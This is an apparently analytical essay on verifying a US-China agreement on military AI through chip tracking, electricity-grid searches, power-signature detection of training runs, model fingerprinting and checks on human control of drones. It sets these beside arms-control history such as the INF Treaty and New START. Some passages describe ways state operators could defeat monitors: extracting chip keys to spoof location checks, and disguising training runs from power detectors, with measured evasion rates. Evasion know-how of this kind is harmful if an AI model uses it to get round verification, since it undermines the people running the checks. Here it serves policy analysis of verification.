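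They conclude that inspectors should focus more on tracking chips and less on finding data centres. An AI agreement would limit how AI chips are used, and most data centres are used for other work. Inspecting them all would also require asking for access to those that run a government's classified networks. Chips come from very few factories. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all advanced processors, three companies produce the accompanying memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at fewer than twenty plants could register each new chip and track it to a monitored site. They would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

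Counting AI chips to verify an agreement between the United States and China would be difficult. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces, so China would have to let foreigners count the output of a strategic industry that American sanctions have targeted. Some Chinese companies also hold American chips that they obtained in breach of export controls. Declaring those chips would mean admitting the breach, so the companies might stay silent even if their government wanted to comply.

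Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted it could make another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to prevent this.

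### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity use can also help inspectors find unregistered chips. Parshall asked how many inspections it would take to find a covert training run spread across many small sites in the United States. His smallest site has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would let an owner keep unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Few businesses use power so evenly. In one sample of buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent came close to a constant load, so chips on their own meter would stand out.

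Chips behind the meter of a factory or a hospital would not, and inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a 16-chip cluster. If k of them really contain one, and inspectors visit a randomly chosen share f of the sites, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Larger violations are easier to catch because every extra site is another chance of discovery. A run of 10^26 FLOP, finished within two years, would need about 130 such sites. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by visiting 2.3 percent of the candidates over the two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites. For the same chance of finding one, inspectors would have to visit a fifth of the candidates, about 24,000 a year, or about 40,000 a year in the least favourable case. Even this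 is conceivable, since the US workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

This kind of search has a precedent. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at thousands of sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power customers' meters recorded.

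But Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, that the covert chips run on grid power, and that every visit to a site with covert chips finds them. State-owned companies run China's grid, so the government could alter the readings to hide a covert programme before handing them over. These figures are therefore more useful for understanding how Washington could catch a cheating American company, and perhaps reassure Beijing, than for understanding how it could check on the Chinese state.

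### The work the chips do

If both countries declared their data centres and agreed that some could run finished models but not train new ones, an inspector would need to tell the two activities apart, preferably without reading anyone's code.

Power readings can also help show whether a data centre is training AI. When thousands of chips train a model, they compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second. Power use drops by about 30 percent in each pause. Chips that answer users' requests don't have this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the rhythm in readings from a single meter on the site's power supply. Because a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or fail, the detector uses a tracking method from sonar. It compares all the ways the rhythm could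 have drifted over the recording, picks the best fit, and raises an alarm if that fit stands out clearly from the noise.

In simulated data centres where the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method caught at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of readings, with false alarms at 1 percent of honest sites. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm did just as well while the rhythm held steady, but its detection rate fell to 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter only has to take two readings a second, and the inspecting side can own and seal it.

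Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But a large training run lasts for weeks, and after one day the detector had caught 87 percent of the runs using this disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. More time would not have helped much with the other 13 percent, because nearly all of them looked too much like an honest site for the evidence to build up.

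In a small training experiment, the operator also needed 93 percent more compute to get an equally good model when using the disguise. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would accomplish only as much as about 52,000 chips running without it. Another disguise required 267 percent more compute, and the detector still caught every run within six hours.

These are the most encouraging numbers in the field, but nobody has repeated them at a real data centre. The power readings came from a simulation, and the costs came from a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some honest jobs, such as working through a large batch of documents, can also use power rhythmically and set off a false alarm. Equipment that smooths a site's power use, which some operators may install to help the grid, could weaken the signal unless inspectors place a meter between it and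 the chips. Kimpson and colleagues also report that a different method, based on sensors inside real chips, identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent when the operator disguised the hardest cases.

A fuller check would compare the work a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The operator keeps sealed records of each job. Inspectors pick some at random and rerun parts of them on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They then add up the hours the declared jobs would have taken and compare the total with the hours the chips were running. If few hours are unaccounted for, the chips had too little time for a large forbidden run. Someone would first have to build the trusted cluster, and Washington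 and Beijing would each have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

### The models themselves

An agreement might allow large models but forbid some abilities, such as planning cyberattacks on early-warning radars. Inspectors would then have to test the model and confirm that it was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests inside a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would get the results without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a digital fingerprint would show whether the same weights were running elsewhere.

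The fingerprint can confirm that a declared copy is genuine, but it can't rule out other copies. Scher and Thiergart call the science of evaluating models immature, and a general model that passes its tests today can acquire a forbidden skill next month with a little extra training. They also warn that current chips may not withstand a determined state trying to break into the protected part.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty for military AI. Their methods cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose. A system that recognises warships in drone video, for example, could be far too small for any of these checks to detect.

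### Weapons and human control

The two governments would learn very little from monitoring compute about whether each was keeping its promises. Suppose an agreement let both navies keep attack drones but required a person to approve every strike on a crewed ship. Inspectors could account for every chip in both countries and still not know whether either navy was following that rule.

A company might openly train an image model for port management or insurance without violating the agreement. A navy could then use a few dozen chips to adapt that model to guide a weapon.

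A navy could build drones that wait for an operator's approval and load different software later. An inspector could confirm only what software was on a drone on the day of the inspection. The American and Chinese navies would both have a legitimate reason to keep an autonomous mode in reserve, since an enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator.

Whether a human really decides is the hardest thing to check. A log can record that an officer approved each target, but it would look compliant even if the officer approved forty targets in ten minutes, or one every fifteen seconds. Those approvals would meet the loose standard of the Shenzhen understanding. Under a stricter standard, inspectors would have to judge how much attention the officer had paid, and neither side would let them into the command post. The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons has the same problem, because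 neither president will let the other country watch how a launch decision is made.

A monitor could still find indirect evidence. If one operator controls two hundred drones in an exercise, individual approval is probably a formality. If drones keep choosing new targets after jamming has cut their link, nobody is approving the attacks. Manuals, intercepted orders and defectors could reveal what crews learn to do. Baker and colleagues include interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work among their six approaches to verification. These are likely to be more useful than any meter for verifying human control, because thousands of sailors know about a practice used across a whole fleet. But a large workforce does not guarantee exposure, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

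### What inspections give away

Giving inspectors more access would settle some of these questions, but governments usually refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that refusing can be reasonable even for a state that is complying with the agreement. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns where the legal weapons are, how well the base is guarded and how to attack it.

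They put this into a formal model. One state might arm in secret, and the other monitors it. In each short period the effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The monitor detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G the military gain from arming successfully, compared with getting caught and punished. As in the earlier model of cheating, δ is the weight that a government gives to the next period. An agreement can deter cheating if

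δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left-hand side is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is the least transparency the monitor can accept. This minimum rises when the weapon is faster to build or more decisive, and military AI could be both.

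Transparency (τ) also has an upper limit. As τ rises, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a war, until it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. The inspected state won't allow more transparency than that. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one.

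If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat. In the earlier model, an agreement was sometimes impossible because punishment was delayed by a year, whereas Coe and Vaynman let the monitor react almost at once. They also assume that a successful effort to arm immediately becomes public. But a state that had secretly trained a better battle-planning system might hide it until a war, and the monitor would then need a higher τ than their inequality suggests.

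Their historical cases fit the argument well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The obstruction helped convince Washington that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

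For the United States and China, the trade-off between transparency and security is likely to be severe, because the same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency at different times of day. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a state that controls its press and whose armed forces own the relevant sites, a description that fits China better than the United States. But American companies have more advanced models that inspectors could steal.

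### Why military AI is an awkward case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every weapon is related to a technology with civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies by two further criteria. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would come across.

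| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970: the "dead zone" |

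A technology is in the dead zone if inspectors would have to look closely to verify compliance and would learn too much by doing so. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies there. Only biotechnology has a significant agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

A technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so American negotiators demanded inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and looked nothing like space rockets. The United States dropped the demand, and the two countries then agreed to the first limits on strategic missiles.

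Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will end up in the dead zone for arms control, because the signs of military use are inside the source code and AI will be part of almost everything. Their argument is convincing for target recognition, drone autonomy and command software, but less so for large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips is big, hot and expensive, and Kimpson and colleagues detect training without seeing any code. Vaynman and Volpe also wrote in 2023, before most of the research on detecting training existed. In their classification, training the largest models probably belongs somewhere near nuclear technology, and weapons software deep in the dead zone.

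Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use technologies in the dead zone, rather than whether they own them. The US-China pledges already do this. The drawback, Vaynman and Volpe say, is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better sensors may be counterproductive. Its example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To allow checks, each side would hand over data on chip use, outages and power. The country receiving it could use an AI system to combine that data with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, and work out how fast the other could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. It might also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better tools.

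A government that fears verification will be used for espionage will hand over less data. The other side is then less sure about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of espionage. Each improvement in AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it reveals more from the same data.

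Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government's number reflected a political judgement, not a scientific one, about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only ones that needed inspectors.

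The argument is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure anything, and the cycle depends on better monitoring also being more revealing, which it not always is. A power meter that reports only "training" or "no training" reveals far less than an inspector in the server room. Daley proposes designing for what he calls filterability, so that the inspected side can verify exactly what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown it for a whole agreement involving a hostile intelligence service.

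Baker and colleagues give the fullest reply. They designed their six approaches to protect secrets, and intend each to provide evidence even if the others fail. Besides interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, they propose security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. Sealed equipment that both sides have examined would analyse the results and release only a verdict on compliance. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe would then be much milder, because the monitor would learn little that could help it in a war.

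The engineering looks feasible, and Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and the researchers expect that a capable state could get around the technical verification methods until someone has built the devices and tested them against attack. The sealed equipment would also have to withstand the world's two best-resourced intelligence services.

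Nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures and had caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret nuclear sites, most seriously in Iraq before 1991, and governments strengthened the rules as a result. Baker thinks AI verification could also grow from a limited system into a strong one, provided that engineers first develop methods that protect secrets. However, the nuclear record leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. Nuclear inspectors also had the advantage of looking for uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive. AI inspectors could reasonably look for chips instead, but they could not track software the same way.

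### What an alarm means

Even a good detector leaves considerable doubt when violations are rare. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that China is cheating, and their detector raises an alarm in 90 percent of cases when a state is cheating and in 10 percent of cases when it isn't. If the alarm goes off, the chance that China is cheating rises to only 50 percent.

Out of 1,000 such situations, China would be cheating in 100, and the detector would catch 90 of them. China would be honest in the other 900, and the detector would raise a false alarm in 90 of those. Half of the 180 alarms would be false, so the chance that China is cheating when an alarm sounds is 50 percent, though many people would guess 90.

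A second alarm would raise the figure from 50 to 90 percent, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If the same legitimate batch of documents triggers both, the second alarm adds nothing. A low false-alarm rate helps more. At the rates Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation, 87 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms, one alarm would raise the analysts' estimate from 10 percent to about 99 percent. They would then be nearly certain that a declared site was secretly training a model, but they still would not know whether it was for a weapon.

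Evidence about human control would probably be much weaker. Suppose analysts would see drones keep attacking under jamming 60 percent of the time if there were a violation, and 30 percent of the time if there were an innocent explanation, such as an order given before the link failed. An analyst who initially thought a violation was 10 percent likely should raise that estimate only to 18 percent after seeing such an attack.

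The starting estimate matters as much as the detector. The table applies the original detector, with its 90 percent hit rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate, to three starting estimates.

| Belief that the rival is cheating | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

An official who trusted Beijing could correctly calculate an 8 percent chance of a violation from the same report that led an official who already suspected Beijing to correctly calculate a 90 percent chance.

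## How a compliance dispute ends an agreement

Officials who believe a rival is cheating have to convince allies, legislators and eventually the public before a treaty ends, which can take ten years. The accusing government usually raises the issue in private first, then goes public after the rival denies it. The accused state makes its own accusations, and in the end one side suspends its obligations or withdraws. Meanwhile, inspections and data exchanges stop, and military planners start assuming the worst.

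The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went through most of this process between 2008 and 2019. The dispute was about a missile's range, which nobody could determine by looking at the missile, so it is a better parallel to AI than most missile disputes.

### The INF Treaty and the Russian missile

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each country then relied on its own intelligence.

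*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a US press briefing from November 2018, explained how Russia had hidden its violation. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if it were a naval weapon. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as if it were a short-range army weapon. Each flight could pass for a legal test, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

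The dates below come from Coats and from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

| Date | Russia, by later American accounts | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Begins secret development | |
| 2008 | Is starting test flights | Notices activity that raises concern |
| Late 2011 | Continues testing | Begins telling members of Congress |
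| 2013 | Continues testing | Raises the matter with Moscow |
| July 2014 | Denies any violation | Accuses Russia publicly without naming the missile |
| December 2016 | Deploys the missile | |
| November 2017 | Admits that the missile exists | Names the missile |
| November 2018 | Has several battalions in the field | Explains how Russia disguised the tests |

Washington took about five years to ask Moscow about the scheme and ten to tell the public how it worked. Part of the delay is understandable because the early flights had an innocent explanation and publishing evidence can expose a source. Some Republicans also accused the Obama administration of keeping quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010.

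For five years, Russian officials gave nearly the same answer, denying wrongdoing and asking for more information. Coats took the requests as an attempt to find out how the Americans had caught Russia. He may have been right, but an honest government accused over an unnamed missile would also deny the charge and ask which missile. An accuser therefore learns little from a private query unless it discloses some of its evidence. According to Woolf (2014), in *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty*, the two sides met in Moscow two months after the public accusation and had what the State Department called a "useful exchange of views", but the Russian response did not "assuage" American concerns.

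The United States eventually gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Russia admitted having the missile only after a White House official, Christopher Ford, named it in a speech on November 29, 2017 (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). Russian officials then said that it was an upgraded short-range missile and that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres, but they never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher.

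The strongest public evidence emerged after the treaty had ended. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and Reuters, citing a Ukrainian official, reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is correct, Russia's denial was false.

Russia made three main counter-charges. Two were fairly weak objections to the target missiles that the United States used in missile defence tests and to American armed drones, which Russia wanted to count as cruise missiles. The third concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for several kinds of missile, including long-range Tomahawks. The United States had installed it on land in Romania to fire defensive interceptors, and Russia argued that it could fire Tomahawks from there too. The State Department replied that the Romanian site lacked the necessary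 software and fire-control equipment, but Russia could not check the software.

At a final meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, saying that an inspection could not establish the missile's range and that Russia had to destroy every 9M729. They were right about the inspection, but their demand left Russia no way to settle the dispute without admitting a violation.

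### The American withdrawal and the part China played

Donald Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and a buildup of the same kind of missile by China, which had never joined. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did not formally declare Russia in "material breach" until six weeks later, when he gave it 60 days to comply. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on August 2.

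China's absence mattered because its rocket force depended on the types of missile that Washington had given up. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of that force's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. China did not want to join because it would have had to scrap most of its missile force, while the United States kept its missiles on ships and aircraft.

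The next steps suggest that Asia weighed heavily in the decision. On August 3, the day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that he wanted to place ground-based missiles in Asia, preferably within months. On August 18 the United States launched a Tomahawk from the ground on an island off California and flew it more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon could do this so soon because the treaty had allowed research, which Congress had funded since the 2018 defence budget. The missile left from a Mk-41 launcher, which showed that Russia's complaint had some basis, though it did not prove that the site in Romania had the software to fire a Tomahawk.

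Deployment took much longer than Esper had hoped. In April 2024 the US Army brought a Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk missiles, to the northern Philippines for an exercise and then left it there, within range of the Chinese coast. It sent another to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. Beijing objected both times. In August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles, citing the American deployments in Europe and Asia. The treaty's end had made the American deployments near China possible, although China had never been a party to it.

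### The legal ways out

A state can usually leave an arms-control treaty legally. Most of these treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and no court reviews that decision. The party only has to explain the events and wait out the notice period, which was six months for the INF Treaty and three for New START.

The right to suspend a treaty for material breach comes from general treaty law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If one party to a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend the treaty or end it. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. An accuser can stop complying sooner by suspending a treaty than by withdrawing from it, but it has to allege a serious violation, and again it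 decides for itself whether one occurred. The United States both suspended the INF Treaty and withdrew from it. Congress had already said the United States was entitled to suspend, but left the formal finding of a breach to the president.

An agreement can expire without either party accusing the other of a violation or giving a reason. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021.

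Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The treaty had no suspension clause, and Putin tied Russia's return to its duties to American support for Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover. The United States said the suspension was legally invalid and responded with what lawyers call countermeasures, in which a state stops performing some of its own duties to push a violator back into compliance and resumes them if the violator complies. The countermeasures failed, and neither side sent the other the data the treaty required again.

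### New START after the inspections stopped

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Silos and submarines can be counted from satellite images, but the warheads under a missile's nose cone can't. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

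The inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and the data exchanges ended with Russia's suspension. In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said the halt included notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia then clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

American intelligence agencies could still see a good deal. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* relates that the State Department, in its report for 2024, had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits. But the department also said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. Officials had no inspectors to look into a doubt of that size, so it remained in the record, and American opponents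 of arms control could cite it.

The range of possible Russian deployments is much wider than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines without building new missiles. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. Both countries could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers fairly quickly. A planner who can no longer count the other side's warheads has to consider that it may have already begun adding them.

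In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer left out inspections, data exchanges and Russia's newest types of strategic weapon. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, thinks Putin mainly wanted to avoid the cost of a race during the war in Ukraine.

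*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States has made no matching promise and has prepared to expand its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that Congress has provided money to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had complained for years that it could not confirm that the closed tubes were permanently unusable, and the plan to reopen them suggests that they weren't.

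Neither government has announced exceeding the old limits. On October 28, 2026, Balzer was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the Trump administration should load more warheads, which suggests that it had not yet done so on any scale known to outsiders. The Kremlin said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

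On November 19, in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Restraint seems to have outlasted the treaty by ten months so far, but it depends on one conditional Russian promise that neither side can fully check.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

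The United States and China have already had one compliance dispute over software. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It was not a treaty and had no verification, though officials from both countries met regularly to discuss cybercrime.

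In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported that the number of successful break-ins it detected by 72 hacker groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and was steepest in the months just before the two leaders met. Another firm, CrowdStrike, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government try to break into seven American companies in the three weeks after the pledge, beginning the day after it was made.

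There are several explanations for the timing. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and in the summer of 2015 it was openly preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which probably ended much of the hacking that officers did on the side for money. A less comforting possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. As work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, the intrusions became more careful, and FireEye could count only those it detected.

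The threat of sanctions probably contributed more to the cutback than the pledge did. If Chinese leaders wanted to avoid sanctions, they had reason to cut back before the summit and to sign a promise there. That would also explain why the cutback didn't last once the threat had faded, though nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm that this was their motive.

The two governments reaffirmed their 2015 pledge in October 2017. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside its terms. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials called the hacking a violation of the pledge. Beijing accused Washington of making up the facts. More accusations followed in 2021. Neither government withdrew from the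 pledge, but it came to serve mainly as a basis for American accusations against China.

The wording made such accusations hard to prove. The promise covered theft meant to help companies, so stealing a jet engine design was a violation if the design was meant for an airline supplier but not if it was meant for the air force. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a particular group, but they can rarely show what the government intended to do with the files.

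### How much cheating is too much

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that politicians decide how much risk to accept from violations that a government's instruments might miss. The number of inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks was one such decision, and Daley gives another example from the debate over a ban. Physicists had shown that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Both sides had some scientific support, but opponents of a ban assumed muffling a test would be easy and said any chance of a hidden test was too much, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret.

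Gallagher's point applies to violations as well as to verification. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for Ronald Reagan, suggested in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it caught any militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. The INF Treaty did fairly well by this standard, because American intelligence agencies noticed the Russian activity about eight years before Russia deployed the missile. Jim Mattis, soon to be Trump's defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", but by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

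Russia had deployed more missiles by then, but the basic finding had not changed since 2014. Given that finding, Obama's officials had concluded that the treaty was still worth saving. Trump's administration said the same in December 2017, but ten months later Trump decided to leave the treaty.

### Cheating or changed interests

The simplest explanation of the collapse is that cheating destroys agreements. On this view, no democracy can keep observing a limit that its rival openly ignores, and an unanswered violation makes every other agreement look worthless, as Mattis also warned. Another explanation is that agreements end when an important party stops wanting the limits, and cheating gives it an opportunity to leave. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) favoured a version of this for the INF Treaty and pointed to John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser. In 2011, three years before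 Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, Bolton and Paula DeSutter had argued in the Wall Street Journal for either bringing other countries into it or abandoning it.

A few well-known cases help to separate the two explanations.

| Agreement | Serious violation of the limits? | Did Washington still want the limits? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, to 1992 | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes | Survived |
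| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1983–1989 | Yes, a forbidden radar | Congress mostly did; the White House was divided | Survived |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002 | None that Washington gave as its reason | No | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, 2014–2019 | Yes | Yes at first, then no | United States withdrew |
| New START, 2023–2026 | None on a large scale | Not without China | Expired |

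In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such installations. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. By 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States more than he wanted the radar, and Soviet officials admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to tear it down.

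In these five cases, whether the agreement survived was more closely related to Washington's interest in the limits than to the cheating. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, was open about this when New START expired, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. But five cases are very few, and it is easy to find a change of interests after a treaty has ended.

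The two explanations also overlap. Russia's own interests had shifted before it cheated. By 2007 Putin was complaining that Russia's neighbours could build missiles it could not, and Coats believed Moscow wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia quietly rearmed. On the American side, the violation weakened the people who would otherwise have defended the treaty. NATO governments that wanted to keep it endorsed the American finding in December 2018, which is hard to imagine if Russia had complied. The United States probably left because its interests had changed, and Russia's cheating kept the political damage of leaving small.

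If this is right, a US-China agreement on military AI could be at risk well before either country violates it. Suppose the two countries limited autonomous drones, and Russia, which had not signed, started selling advanced ones to North Korea. The United States might then want to leave the agreement even if China had complied fully, and an ambiguous report about a Chinese exercise would become more useful as a justification for leaving.

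### How the steps would change for an AI pledge

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is much more like the 2015 hacking pledge than like a missile treaty, so a dispute over it would probably skip several of the steps above.

There would be no obvious channel for a private query. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission where each side could raise complaints. It met in 2016 and 2017 and settled nothing, but both governments knew its purpose. The two governments could use the new AI incident channel to discuss a drone attack if they agreed that it counted as an incident. American officials would also have to decide how much to reveal. Radars and satellites can record a missile test flight, but evidence that a Chinese unit no longer approves each strike might come from one intercepted order or one person.

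A dispute could also begin in public and move to private talks. DiNanno publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test, and during the year American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss the allegations, the Arms Control Association reports. A government that has already denied a charge in public will find it harder to concede anything in private.

Russia had to deny that its missile flew too far, but China could admit everything about its drones and deny that it had ever promised otherwise. Even the better-established principle of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons has "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms", according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). China could also easily accuse the United States in return, because American policy does not require a person to approve each shot either. As with the launchers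 in Romania, each government would be asking the other to take its word about software.

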